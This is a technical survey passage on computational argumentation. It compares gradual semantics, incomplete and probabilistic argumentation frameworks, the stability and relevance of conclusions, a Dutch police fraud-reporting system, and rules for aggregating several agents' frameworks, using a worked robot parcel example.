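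Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, write both in one form. A program first combines the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers into a single number g, which is positive if support prevails and negative if attack does. It then adjusts the base strength b:

final strength = b − b · h(−g) + (1 − b) · h(g)

If g is positive, the argument moves part of the way from b towards 1, and h(g) is the fraction of that distance it covers. If g is negative, it moves towards 0 by the fraction h(−g). The two semantics differ in how they compute g and h:

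| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| g | product of (1 − strength) over all attackers, minus the same product over all supporters | sum of supporters' strengths, minus sum of attackers' strengths |
| h(x) for positive x | x | x² / (1 + x²) |
| h(x) otherwise | 0 | 0 |

An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base strength, because a product over no arguments is 1 and a sum over none is 0.

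### One claim, two verdicts

Suppose A starts with no view on whether the parcel is in the north depot and gives that claim a base strength of 0.5. Two robots report seeing it there, and each report has strength 0.5. A delivery receipt from the south depot, with strength 0.9, attacks the claim.

| Step | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
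| Attacker | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| g | 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Size of the adjustment | h(0.15) = 0.15 | h(0.1) = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099 |
| Final strength | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.505 |

If A accepts claims with a strength of at least 0.5, the threshold that Han and colleagues use, it looks for the parcel in the north depot under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD.

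The verdicts differ because quadratic energy adds the strengths of the two reports, and their total of 1.0 exceeds 0.9. DF-QuAD gives them a combined force of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is below 0.9. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent reports is right if each has a 50% chance of being right. Each further report therefore adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1. The function h also matters because squaring makes small differences tiny, so 0.505 is effectively a tie that falls just on the "yes" side of the threshold.

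The choice also affects how easily many weak reports can change the result. If the supporters were strangers whose reports each had a strength of 0.1, ten of them would outweigh the receipt under quadratic energy, whereas DF-QuAD would require 22. Both methods are therefore vulnerable to an agent that adds copies of itself, unlike defeasible logic, where the number of reports makes no difference. If the receipt had strength 1, no number of weaker reports could outweigh it under DF-QuAD, but three reports of 0.5 would be enough under quadratic energy.

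Cases as close as this one may be uncommon in practice. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) tested both semantics and got closely matching results, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim about AI and jobs scores 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under quadratic energy. The gap is large, but the verdict is the same. The paper also reports a score of 0.62 under a third semantics, but this seems to be an error, since the paper's formula for that semantics gives about 0.35.

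### Properties for choosing between semantics

Researchers try to settle such choices by listing properties that any reasonable semantics should have. Alfano and colleagues check twelve such properties; quadratic energy satisfies all of them and DF-QuAD fails five. The table shows some of the main properties in the literature.

| Property | Requirement | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
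| Stability | An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base strength | yes | yes |
| Balance | Equally strong attackers and supporters cancel out | yes | yes |
| Duality | Attack and support have mirror-image effects | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | Adding an attacker or strengthening one always lowers a strength that isn't already 0, and likewise for supporters in the other direction | no | yes |
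| Open-mindedness | Enough new evidence can bring any argument close to 0 or 1 | no | yes |

Stability is a special case of balance, as *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) points out. Alfano and colleagues say that DF-QuAD violates monotonicity, while *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) and Yin and colleagues say that it satisfies it, apparently because they define the property differently. Under DF-QuAD, an extra attacker never raises an argument's strength, which satisfies the weaker version of monotonicity, but it sometimes has no effect, which violates the strict version.

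DF-QuAD is not open-minded in the parcel example. Attackers cannot push the claim below 0.375 once the two sightings are in place, however many are added, and supporters cannot raise it above 0.55 once the receipt is. An agent in an open environment may not want early evidence to limit the effect of later evidence in this way.

Saturation also produces odd results at the extremes. Alfano and colleagues consider a claim with base strength 1 and one attacker of strength 1. DF-QuAD reduces the claim's strength to 0. Adding a second such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 returns it to 1, although the claim's attackers outnumber its supporters. Quadratic energy gives 0.5 in both cases.

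They object that quadratic energy counts only the difference between the two sides. Two attackers of strength 1 reduce an unsupported claim from 1 to 0.2, and 1,002 attackers do the same to a claim with 1,000 supporters. They propose reducing g when the sides are nearly balanced. One of their new semantics gives 0.9 for a claim with seven attackers and five supporters, where quadratic energy gives 0.2. It isn't obvious that this is an improvement, because if each argument were an independent piece of evidence of equal weight, the claim's probability would also depend only on the difference. Both semantics satisfy all twelve properties, yet the claim is nearly accepted under one and nearly rejected under the other, so the properties aren't enough to decide which to use.

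### Cycles

When a graph has no cycles, a program can start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and work through the rest in one pass, in linear time. In a cycle, each argument's strength depends on the others, so the usual method starts every argument at its base strength and recalculates until the strengths stop changing, but this doesn't always happen.

In the simplest case, two arguments, North and South, attack each other. If both have base strength 1, DF-QuAD repeatedly sets each argument's strength to 1 minus the other's, so both start at 1 and alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With base strengths of 0.5, they settle at one third. Under quadratic energy, they settle at about 0.68 even with base strengths of 1.

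A continuous version of the update moves each strength gradually towards its newly calculated value, which brings the alternating pair to rest at 0.5. Yin and colleagues report that this has solved the problem in every known case, but that doesn't prove that it always will. Alfano and colleagues describe another approach, scaling down the effect of attackers and supporters, which can guarantee convergence but makes a semantics less open-minded. Without such scaling, their own semantics converged for at least 95% of the 3,000 random graphs in a benchmark.

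### Where base strengths come from

*Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) describes the choice of initial strengths for real discussions as critical but underexplored. This choice can change the feeding robot's decision. When Civit and colleagues give every argument a base strength of 0.5, "slow" gets 0.5 and "fast" gets 0.505 under quadratic energy, so the robot feeds the patient fast. When they give the safety arguments higher base strengths than those about enjoyment, "slow" gets 0.54 and "fast" gets 0.45, so the robot slows down.

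One proposal is to have people rank arguments instead of assigning numbers, with the option of marking one as much more important than another. A function then turns the ranking into base strengths. For example, suppose safety is much more important than relaxation, relaxation is more important than enjoyment, and a "much more" gap is three times an ordinary one. If the scale runs from 0.9 to 0.1, the three base strengths are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. This method uses preferences without deleting any attacks. But somebody has to choose the scale and the ratio, because the ranking doesn't determine them. A scale from 0.9 to 0.85 would fit the same ranking equally well.

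Asking people for numbers directly has a different problem. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people struggle to separate an argument's initial weight from how acceptable it seems once they have heard the objections. A program that treats a rating of acceptability as an initial weight will count the objections twice. For example, one simple semantics divides an argument's initial weight by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers. If someone rates an argument at 0.4 with an objection of strength 0.8 already in mind, the program reduces the rating again, to 0.22.

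Oren and Yun solve this by asking for a range of final strengths and working backwards to base strengths that would produce them. This can also expose inconsistent judgements. Under the same semantics, someone who rates an objection at 0.8 or more can't consistently rate its target above 5/9, because the objection would reduce even a base strength of 1 to 5/9 or less.

### Whom to believe

When arguments come from other agents, base strengths and preferences often depend on the credibility of the source, which agents can also disagree about. Gottifredi, Tamargo and colleagues (2018), in *Arguing about informant credibility in open multi-agent systems*, treat statements about credibility as information that also comes from an informant. Suppose robot D tells A that F is more reliable than E, and E tells A the opposite. Which statement A should believe depends on whether D is more credible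 than E, which may in turn depend on what others have told A. Their system represents these disputes as attacks, including attacks on other attacks, and keeps only the comparisons that survive. The result is a partial order, so some pairs of agents may remain unranked. An agent with no prior view of anyone's credibility still has no initial basis for deciding whom to believe.

Reputation models try to supply a starting point from past behaviour. Kravari and Bassiliades (2016), in *DISARM*, designed one for open systems without a central authority. An agent uses defeasible logic to combine its own experience of a partner with reports from witnesses. Neither is enough alone, because a newcomer has no experience and witnesses may be unwilling to help. Each rating covers six things:

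- response time;
- validity, meaning that the agent is sincere and that what it believes is true;
- completeness, which is roughly the reverse, meaning that the agent says the true things it believes;
- correctness of the service it provided;
- cooperation;
- a general feeling about the outcome.

Each rating also records how important the transaction was and how confident the rater is. Agents keep a white-list of favoured partners and a black-list of those to avoid, and look for ratings through their network of acquaintances.

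Kravari and Bassiliades describe two ways a dishonest agent can cheat. It can provide good service until its reputation is high, then exploit that reputation. Using only recent ratings catches this sooner, but it also makes it easier for the agent to redeem itself with a brief spell of good behaviour, and penalises a reliable agent for a temporary fault. DISARM lets each agent choose how far back to count ratings. A dishonest agent can also leave and return under a new name, which a black-list can't detect. The white-list gives some protection because it favours established partners, but it also puts honest strangers at a disadvantage.

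DISARM was built for choosing partners, so its ratings would need care if used as the base strengths of arguments. A robot that replies quickly and cooperates well may still be wrong about where the parcel is. Of the six criteria DISARM rates, validity is the closest to what A needs to know, but an agent's validity can vary by subject.

### Contesting a strength

Someone who disagrees with a result may want to know what would have to change to alter it. Yin and colleagues add a weight from 0 to 1 to each attack and support, and multiply the attacker's or supporter's strength by it. They describe a base strength as prior belief in an argument and a weight as its relevance to the discussion. In the parcel example, A might believe the delivery receipt but doubt that it refers to this parcel. Under DF-QuAD, lowering the weight of the receipt's attack from 1 to just under 0.83 is enough to raise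 the claim's strength above 0.5.

Yin and colleagues show how to find the range of strengths that changing the weights can give an argument in a graph without cycles. The maximum comes from giving every support a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. The minimum comes from giving direct attacks on the argument a weight of 1 and direct supports a weight of 0, while keeping everything that strengthens the attackers. Every strength in between is also possible. For the parcel claim, the range is 0.05 to 0.875 under DF-QuAD and about 0.28 to 0.75 under quadratic energy.

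To reach a chosen final strength, their algorithm changes each weight very slightly, measures the effect, adjusts all the weights to bring the strength closer to the target, and repeats. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, it always came within 0.01 of the target, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution was guaranteed to exist.

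That isn't true of their own motivating example, in which a user wants to lower a film's score from 0.827 to 0.3. The film's two supporters, its acting and its themes, have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125, and its one attacker has a strength of 0.020. No choice of weights in the formula they use there can bring the score below about 0.78. The user would have to dispute the film's base strength or add new arguments. More generally, the algorithm starts from the result the user wants. Many sets of weights may produce that result, and nothing in the method shows that the set it finds reflects what is relevant.

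### What do the numbers measure?

Prakken (2021) argues in *Philosophical Reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* that much of this research doesn't specify what kind of strength it is calculating. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes three kinds. Logical strength is how well an argument supports its conclusion, alone or given all the other available arguments. Dialectical strength is how well it would stand up to challenges in a debate. Rhetorical strength is how well it persuades an audience.

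An argument can be dialectically stronger than another but less persuasive. For example, "dark clouds are gathering, so the match will be cancelled" is dialectically stronger than "dark clouds are gathering, so it will rain, so the match will be cancelled" because it has fewer steps to attack. But an audience that accepts each of the smaller steps, and not the direct inference, will find the second argument more persuasive. A property that suits one kind of strength may therefore be wrong for another.

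Prakken also tests some popular principles against the structure of arguments:

- **Fewer attackers are better.** One argument has a single attacker that nobody can answer, and another has two attackers that are both open to challenge. The second argument can still recover, but the first can't.
- **More supporters are better.** One argument has a single premise, with one supporter. Another has two premises, with two supporters for the first premise and none for the second. It has more supporters, but also a premise that nobody has backed up.

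He accepts that trading support against attack makes sense when the graph's nodes are statements, such as "we should buy an SUV", and the arrows are reasons for or against them. He doubts that it makes sense when the nodes are whole arguments, with their own premises and inferences. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, warn more generally that abstract models can contain hidden assumptions.

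*An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* (Prakken, 2024) formally defines one of the three kinds, dialectical strength, which depends on how many ways there are to attack an argument successfully as the debate continues. This measure violates most of the principles in the literature. Prakken doesn't consider that a defect, because the principles rest mostly on intuition, and because a measure that counted attackers would reward people for flooding a discussion with nonsense.

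The replies are mostly indirect. Prakken quotes Leila Amgoud's view that an argument's strength depends on the plausibility of its premises, the link from them to the claim, and the prior acceptability of the claim. In her view, attacks expose weaknesses in these. Her answer is clear, and it describes logical strength. To address the missing structure, Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues define gradual semantics for arguments built from logical statements, and *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) does so for another structured system.

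Yin and colleagues' reading of base strengths as prior beliefs also helps, but others read them differently. For Oren and Yun, an initial weight is the trustworthiness of an argument or the certainty of its premises. For Civit and colleagues, it reflects what a user cares about, and for Han and colleagues, it is a model's estimate of whether the argument is valid in context. Prakken's complaint still seems fair, because agreeing that base strengths are prior beliefs wouldn't settle whether two reports of 0.5 should outweigh a receipt of 0.9. To decide between 0.425 and 0.505, A would need to know what the final number is supposed to measure, and then check which formula measures it better.

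## What follows when some arguments or attacks are unknown?

A program needs a graph to calculate strengths or labels, but an agent that is still waiting for answers has only part of one. In the parcel example, robot A knew every argument and attack in the dispute between North and South, and grounded semantics left both undecided because they balanced. If A hasn't received the maintenance log, it doesn't know whether the log lists C's camera as broken. The argument Log may or may not exist, and whether A can collect the parcel depends on it. This is a different kind of ignorance, because reading the log will settle the question about the road but won't help A choose between the depots.

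### Completions

An incomplete framework marks each argument and attack as certain or uncertain. A completion resolves every uncertainty, giving an ordinary Dung framework that contains all the certain arguments and any selection of the uncertain ones. A certain attack is present whenever both its arguments are, but an uncertain attack may be absent even then.

In the parcel example, Blocked certainly attacks Collect, and Log, if it exists, attacks Blocked. There are two completions, which grounded semantics labels as follows:

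| Completion | Log | Blocked | Collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log lists the camera as broken | in | out | in |
| It doesn't | absent | in | out |

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion. Collect is possibly but not necessarily accepted.

Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, describe two ways in which groups end up with incomplete frameworks. People leave out premises they take to be common knowledge, so listeners with different background knowledge may see different attacks in the same conversation. A group can also merge its members' frameworks by marking an element as certain if it appears in all of them and as uncertain if it appears in only some. The merged framework retains every disputed element, but an argument that nineteen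 of twenty agents recognise is marked uncertain, just like one that a single agent put forward.

Each uncertain element can at most double the number of completions, so n of them give at most 2ⁿ. Mailly (2020) points out in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that the number can be lower. If A also doubts whether the log entry would count against C's report, the attack from Log to Blocked is uncertain too, but there are three completions instead of four because the attack can't exist without Log. Even so, twenty uncertain arguments give 1,048,576 completions.

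### What the uncertainty costs

When a semantics can return several extensions, "possibly" and "necessarily" combine with credulous and skeptical acceptance, which gives four questions about any argument. Baumeister and colleagues worked out how hard each one is:

| Is the argument in … | Grounded | Complete | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some extension of some completion? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
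| every extension of some completion? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| some extension of every completion? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| every extension of every completion? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The classes indicate how a program has to use a SAT solver. For an NP-complete or coNP-complete question, the program can translate the whole problem into one formula and call the solver once. For classes with a subscript 2, it has to run one search inside another. The solver finds a completion, and a further call tests it. If the test fails, the program rules out that completion and any others it can show will fail in the same way, then tries again. Σ₃ᵖ adds another level of nested search. Baumeister and colleagues wrote programs for all the hard cases and found them effective in extensive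 tests, so the classes describe worst cases here too.

For preferred and stable semantics, the questions in the top and bottom rows are no harder than the same questions about an ordinary framework, because a single search can look for a completion and an extension of it together. Questions that combine "some" with "every" are harder. Uncertainty adds the most difficulty for grounded semantics, whose questions take polynomial time when the graph is fully known but become NP-complete or coNP-complete even if only the arguments, or only the attacks, are uncertain.

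Under stable semantics, an argument can count as necessarily skeptically accepted even when most completions have no extension. In one of Baumeister and colleagues' examples, five of the eight completions have no stable extension, but an argument f still counts because it belongs to every stable extension of the other three. They therefore define a stricter version of the question that also requires an extension to exist. For stable semantics, this raises the complexity in the bottom row from coNP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete.

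### Uncertainties that depend on each other

An incomplete framework treats its uncertain elements as independent, except that an attack can exist only if both its arguments do. In practice, uncertainties are often linked. Suppose A knows that D's and E's sightings conflict but hasn't worked out which robot it trusts more. There are then three possibilities: only North's attack succeeds, only South's does, or both do.

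Mailly proved that no incomplete framework has exactly these three completions. Each attack is missing from one of the three and present in others, so both attacks would have to be uncertain. But that would allow a fourth completion in which neither attack exists, and there A would accept that the parcel is in both depots. Mailly's rich incomplete frameworks add a third kind of attack, a conflict that certainly exists but whose direction is unknown. This addition doesn't move any of the questions in the table to a harder class.

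However, it doesn't cover every link. Suppose an inspector has closed exactly one of two bridges and A doesn't know which. If each closure is represented by an uncertain argument, an incomplete framework includes a completion in which both bridges are closed. "A is stranded" is then possibly accepted, and A may waste time preparing for something that can't happen. Other researchers have studied correlations between uncertain arguments and between uncertain attacks, and *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers frameworks with incomplete preferences.

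### Which question to ask next

An agent that can ask questions needs to know when to stop. Mailly and Rossit studied an early version of this problem in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), and Odekerken developed it for all three labels in *Arguing with incomplete information* (2024). An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. Under grounded semantics, North is stable because it is undecided whatever the log contains. Collect isn't stable, so A has a reason to read the log.

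When an argument isn't stable, answering some of the open questions may still be pointless. To see this, we can add two uncertainties to the parcel example, which gives it the same structure as one of Odekerken's examples. The first is whether to include Battery, an argument that A's battery is too low for the trip, which would attack Collect. The second is whether A's evidence that the road is open is good enough for Collect to attack Blocked in return. There are now eight completions, and grounded semantics accepts Collect only in the two that include Log but not Battery.

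Confirming or ruling out an uncertain element is relevant to a status if that answer belongs to some minimal set of answers that guarantees the status. For accepting Collect, the relevant steps are confirming Log and ruling out Battery. The return attack is irrelevant because Blocked is out anyway if Log exists, and if Log doesn't exist, the return attack can only raise Collect from "out" to "undecided". Under grounded semantics, a program can test relevance simply by looking for a completion in which the argument lacks the status but would gain it if this one element changed.

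A relevant answer may not be enough, since A still has to check its battery after finding the log entry. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) therefore call a step strongly relevant if every route to a stable answer must include it. Checking the log and checking the battery would both be strongly relevant to establishing that A can collect the parcel. A low battery would be enough to establish that it can't, so A could skip the log. Xiong and Zhang apply strong relevance to the question of whether a given set of arguments is an extension. Finding the relevant elements then takes only polynomial time under admissible, stable and complete semantics, but they found no polynomial-time method for grounded semantics.

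Odekerken reports that, for single arguments under grounded semantics, checking stability is coNP-complete and checking relevance is NP-complete. Checking relevance to skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. The algorithms for grounded semantics use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy given rules. To test whether Collect is stably "in", the solver searches for a completion in which Collect is not "in". If there is none, Collect is stably "in". In Odekerken's experiments on 500 random frameworks with 50 to 250 arguments and 10% to 40% of elements uncertain, this test took 7 milliseconds on average. Listing all the relevant elements took longer, but it was faster when the program first deleted everything with no path of attacks leading to the argument in question.

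In a rule-based system such as ASPIC+, the unknowns are usually facts, and one new fact can create several arguments at once. Odekerken and colleagues therefore mark certain literals as "queryable", meaning that the system may still learn whether they are true. Stability is again coNP-complete, at least without strict rules or preferences, which matches the result of Di Florio and colleagues for defeasible logic. Deciding relevance is harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster approximate algorithm for stability. It sometimes classifies a stable conclusion as unstable but never the reverse, so the agent may ask an unnecessary question but won't stop asking too early.

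Stability is a weaker guarantee in open environments, because the completions contain only arguments and attacks that somebody has already listed as possible. If a new robot raises an objection that nobody foresaw, a "stable" conclusion can still be overturned. The guarantee is strongest where designers can list all the relevant questions in advance, as with a legal definition.

### Online fraud and the Netherlands Police

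The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, mostly about fake web shops and dishonest second-hand sellers. Many complaints submitted through their old web form lacked essential facts, so analysts had to contact the complainants. Odekerken gives a fictitious but typical example in which someone agrees to buy a PlayStation from a seller in a distant city and has received nothing after two weeks. The complaint leaves out whether the buyer paid.

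Since September 2019, an argumentation system on the police website has asked for the missing facts. It works in these steps:

1. The citizen describes what happened, and the system uses hand-written text patterns to pick out facts, such as non-delivery. The citizen can correct any mistakes.
2. The system builds arguments from these facts with 43 rules, based on the article of the Dutch Criminal Code that defines fraud. In simplified form, one rule is that if the buyer paid, received nothing and fell for a deceptive trick, it is fraud.
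3. The approximate algorithm checks whether seven conclusions are stable. Each corresponds to a follow-up action, such as accepting the complaint or passing it to a human expert.
4. If any of them isn't stable, the system lists the relevant questions and asks the one with the highest priority. Domain experts set the order of priority.
5. Once all seven are stable, it stops and gives its advice with an explanation.

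The system can ask about 15 facts. Each may be true, false or still unknown, which would allow 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 states of knowledge. But many of the facts are linked; for example, someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. Odekerken and colleagues declared such pairs contradictory, which reduces the number of states to 5,443,200 and spares citizens some pointless questions.

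In a speed test, the stability check ran ten times on each of 160,000 sampled sets of answers and took 1.7 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many facts were unknown. The algorithm that lists relevant questions is also approximate. Odekerken reports that it works well with these rules but that nobody has tested its accuracy on other rules.

Writing the rules was harder than running them. The police require people to wait five days after the promised delivery date before reporting fraud, so a complaint can be objected to on the grounds that the buyer hasn't waited long enough. When the team extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer notices in time and doesn't pay, the experts struggled to say whether that objection should still apply. The developers eventually built a tool that displayed the effect of each fact, and gave the experts sample cases to judge. The team had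 also tried machine learning, which required no rules, but it didn't account for missing information and couldn't explain its advice well. The old complaints were also poor training data because busy analysts had often skipped relevant questions.

By the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. Its advice matched the analysts' decisions in about 85% of submitted complaints, and the analysts typically decided without relying on it. Some disagreements arose because analysts had later information, such as the result of an investigation into the same web shop. Citizens polled straight after using the system rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average.

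These results are encouraging for a public service, but the 85% covers only complaints that people submitted. If the system wrongly advised a victim not to file and the victim gave up, no analyst saw the case. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, anyone can ignore the advice and the police process every report they receive. This limits the harm but doesn't show how often victims are wrongly advised not to file. The entry, last changed in November 2025, lists the system as in use and claims, without giving figures, that the police now need fewer follow-up questions. The research organisation TNO studied whether people could understand and use the system, and the police followed its recommendations on language and design.

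The system also treats the citizen's answers as facts that no argument can attack. Its conclusions are therefore stable against new answers, but not against the discovery that an earlier answer was false. A second police tool, which helps analysts identify fraudulent web shops, allows its inputs to be challenged. If its software finds a trustmark logo on a site that isn't registered with the trustmark company, it infers that the logo is fake. An analyst who sees that the image isn't a trustmark can overrule the finding. The tool also lists facts that could change its advice and ways to obtain them, such as making a payment to see whether the money goes to a foreign account.

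### Adding probabilities

"Possibly accepted" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a near certainty. Probabilistic argumentation distinguishes them by giving each uncertain element a probability of existing. In the simplest version, a completion's probability is the product of the probabilities of its uncertain elements being present or absent, and an argument's probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of the completions that accept it. If Log exists with probability 0.8 and Battery with probability 0.3, Collect is accepted with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability of the return attack doesn't affect this result, as expected for an irrelevant element.

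The 0.8 is the chance that the log contains the entry, not a strength as in gradual semantics. If the log does contain it, the entry defeats Blocked completely. Other methods assign probabilities to labellings and can represent both kinds of ignorance together. For example, Collect can be "in" with probability 0.56 while North is "undecided" with probability 1.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the elements are independent, which can be badly wrong when agents share sources. Suppose that, instead of the log, A is waiting for robots G and H, each of which has a 50% chance of reporting that C's camera is broken. Either report would defeat Blocked, and there is nothing wrong with the battery. The probability that Collect is accepted then depends on how the two reports are related. It is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if they are independent, 0.5 if both robots would be repeating the same notice,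 and 1 if exactly one of them is sure to receive the notice and report it.

Twenty independent elements need 20 probabilities, but without the independence assumption, a full description of how they might depend on one another needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575. A Bayesian network can need far fewer because it records only the direct dependencies, but somebody has to know what those are. Mailly notes that the probabilities may not be available at all, and incomplete frameworks are meant for that situation.

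Adding up the probabilities of all the completions also becomes impractical as their number grows. A program can instead draw completions at random and count how many of them the argument is accepted in. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.005. More draws reduce this error but don't correct a false assumption of independence. In the police system, a model that treated the 15 facts as independent, each equally likely to be true, false or unknown, would assign 62% of the probability to combinations that the rules exclude.

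## How can conflicting evaluations be combined into one?

An incomplete framework can record what a group disagrees about, but not how many agents hold each view. A group that has to act usually needs one answer, and it may want that answer to depend on those numbers. An aggregation rule is a function that combines several agents' frameworks or labellings into one. Which rule is suitable depends partly on whether the agents disagree about which arguments attack which, or share a graph and disagree about which arguments to accept.

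### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose three scouts send reports *a*, *b* and *c*. In *a*, the first scout criticises the camera used for *b*. In *b*, the second criticises the camera used for *c*, and in *c*, the third criticises the camera used for *a*. Three agents read the reports. Each judges two of the criticisms serious enough to count as attacks and dismisses the other.

| | Attacks recognised | Grounded extension |
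|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a→b, b→c | {a, c} |
| Agent 2 | b→c, c→a | {a, b} |
| Agent 3 | c→a, a→b | {b, c} |
| Majority | a→b, b→c, c→a | empty |

Two of the three agents recognise each attack, so the majority recognises them all. These attacks form a cycle. Because every argument is attacked, grounded semantics accepts none of the reports, although each agent accepted two. Voting directly on the reports is no better, because two agents accept each report. The majority therefore accepts all three, even though every agent sees two serious conflicts among them.

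*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) relates such cycles to the Condorcet paradox in elections, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

### Merging by distance

Instead of voting on each attack, a group can look for the framework that is closest to those of all its members. Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, do this in three steps:

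1. **Expansion.** Each agent adds the arguments that only others knew about. It adopts an attack involving a new argument if all the agents who know both arguments recognise it. If those agents disagree, it marks the attack as unknown.
2. **Merging.** The distance between two frameworks is the number of attacks that someone would have to add or delete to make them identical, with half a point wherever only one of them marks an attack as unknown. A program finds the frameworks with the smallest combined distance from all the agents.
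3. **Voting.** Several frameworks may tie. The group can then accept a set of arguments if, for example, it is part of an extension in at least half of them.

Expansion lets a group accept an argument that no member accepts. In the parcel example, suppose one robot knows only about Blocked and Collect, and another knows only about Log and Blocked. The first robot rejects Collect because of the fallen tree, and the second doesn't know about it, so no vote on accepted arguments could select Collect. After expansion, both robots know that Log attacks Blocked and Blocked attacks Collect, and Collect is accepted in the merged framework. Coste-Marquis and colleagues use a similar example to argue against voting on conclusions.

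The result also depends on how the program combines distances. In one of their examples with four agents, one candidate framework is at distances of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2 from the agents, and another is at 1, 1.5, 1 and 3. Adding the distances leaves a tie at 6.5. Minimising the largest distance rules out the second candidate, which suits a group that wants a result that is not too far from any agent.

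Neither method helps with the scouts' reports, because both produce the cycle. The cycle is at distance 1 from each agent's framework, for a total of 3. Each agent's framework is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 4. The cycle therefore has both a smaller total and a smaller largest distance. Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that if all the agents know the same arguments, minimising the total is equivalent to a majority vote on each attack.

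They also suggest considering only frameworks without cycles, each of which has a single extension that is easy to compute. With this restriction, the agents' own three frameworks tie at a total distance of 4. Each report is in the extension of two of these frameworks, but each pair of reports appears together in only one. By majority, the group could accept any one report but no two together, so it is not much closer to resolving the original disagreement.

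### What survives aggregation

Agents who disagree about attacks may still agree on something important, such as that a particular argument is acceptable. Chen and Endriss ask when a property that all the agents' frameworks share will also hold in the combined one. They assume that every agent considers the same arguments. Their theorems use six conditions on an aggregation rule:

- **Independence:** whether the group accepts an attack depends only on which agents recognise that attack.
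- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all attacks alike.
- **Anonymity:** the rule treats all agents alike.
- **Monotonicity:** extra support for an accepted attack never causes the group to reject it.
- **Unanimity:** the group accepts any attack that everyone recognises.
- **No invention:** the group never accepts an attack that nobody recognises.

Majority voting satisfies all six properties, as does the nomination rule, which accepts an attack if at least one agent recognises it. A dictatorship copies one agent's framework and violates anonymity. An agent has a veto if the group can accept only attacks that the agent recognises.

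| Shared property | Rules that preserve it | Conditions assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A given set is conflict-free | all | no invention |
| A given set is admissible | only nomination | all six; at least 4 arguments |
| A given set is a stable extension | nomination, perhaps others | none |
| A given argument is acceptable (grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics) | only dictatorships | independence, neutrality, unanimity, no invention; at least 4 arguments |
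| A given set is the grounded extension | only dictatorships | the same, with at least 5 arguments |
| Every preferred extension is stable | only dictatorships | the same, with at least 4 arguments |
| The grounded extension isn't empty | only rules that give someone a veto | independence, neutrality; at least as many arguments as agents |
| There are no cycles | only rules that give someone a veto | independence, neutrality; at least as many arguments as agents |

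Majority voting can therefore reject an argument that everyone accepts. Let three agents consider Log, Blocked, Collect and a new argument, Cleared, which is that a crew has removed the fallen tree. They all accept Collect, for different reasons:

- Agent 1 thinks that Blocked attacks Collect but Log attacks Blocked. It dismisses Cleared because the crew removed a different tree.
- Agent 2 thinks that Blocked attacks Collect but Cleared attacks Blocked. It dismisses Log because the entry is about another robot's camera.
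- Agent 3 recognises no attacks, because it thinks that the report is about a different road.

The attack on Collect gets two votes, but each of the two replies to the attack gets only one. Majority voting therefore keeps the attack, discards both replies and rejects Collect.

The nomination rule would keep both replies and accept Collect. If every agent considers a set admissible, any agent that nominates an attack on the set also nominates a reply from within it, so the combined framework contains both. This guarantee doesn't cover an argument that the agents accept as part of different sets. Suppose one agent recognises only that Blocked attacks Collect and Log attacks Blocked, and another recognises only that a record of repairs to the camera attacks Log. Both accept Collect. Under nomination, the repair record defeats Log, so Blocked defeats Collect.

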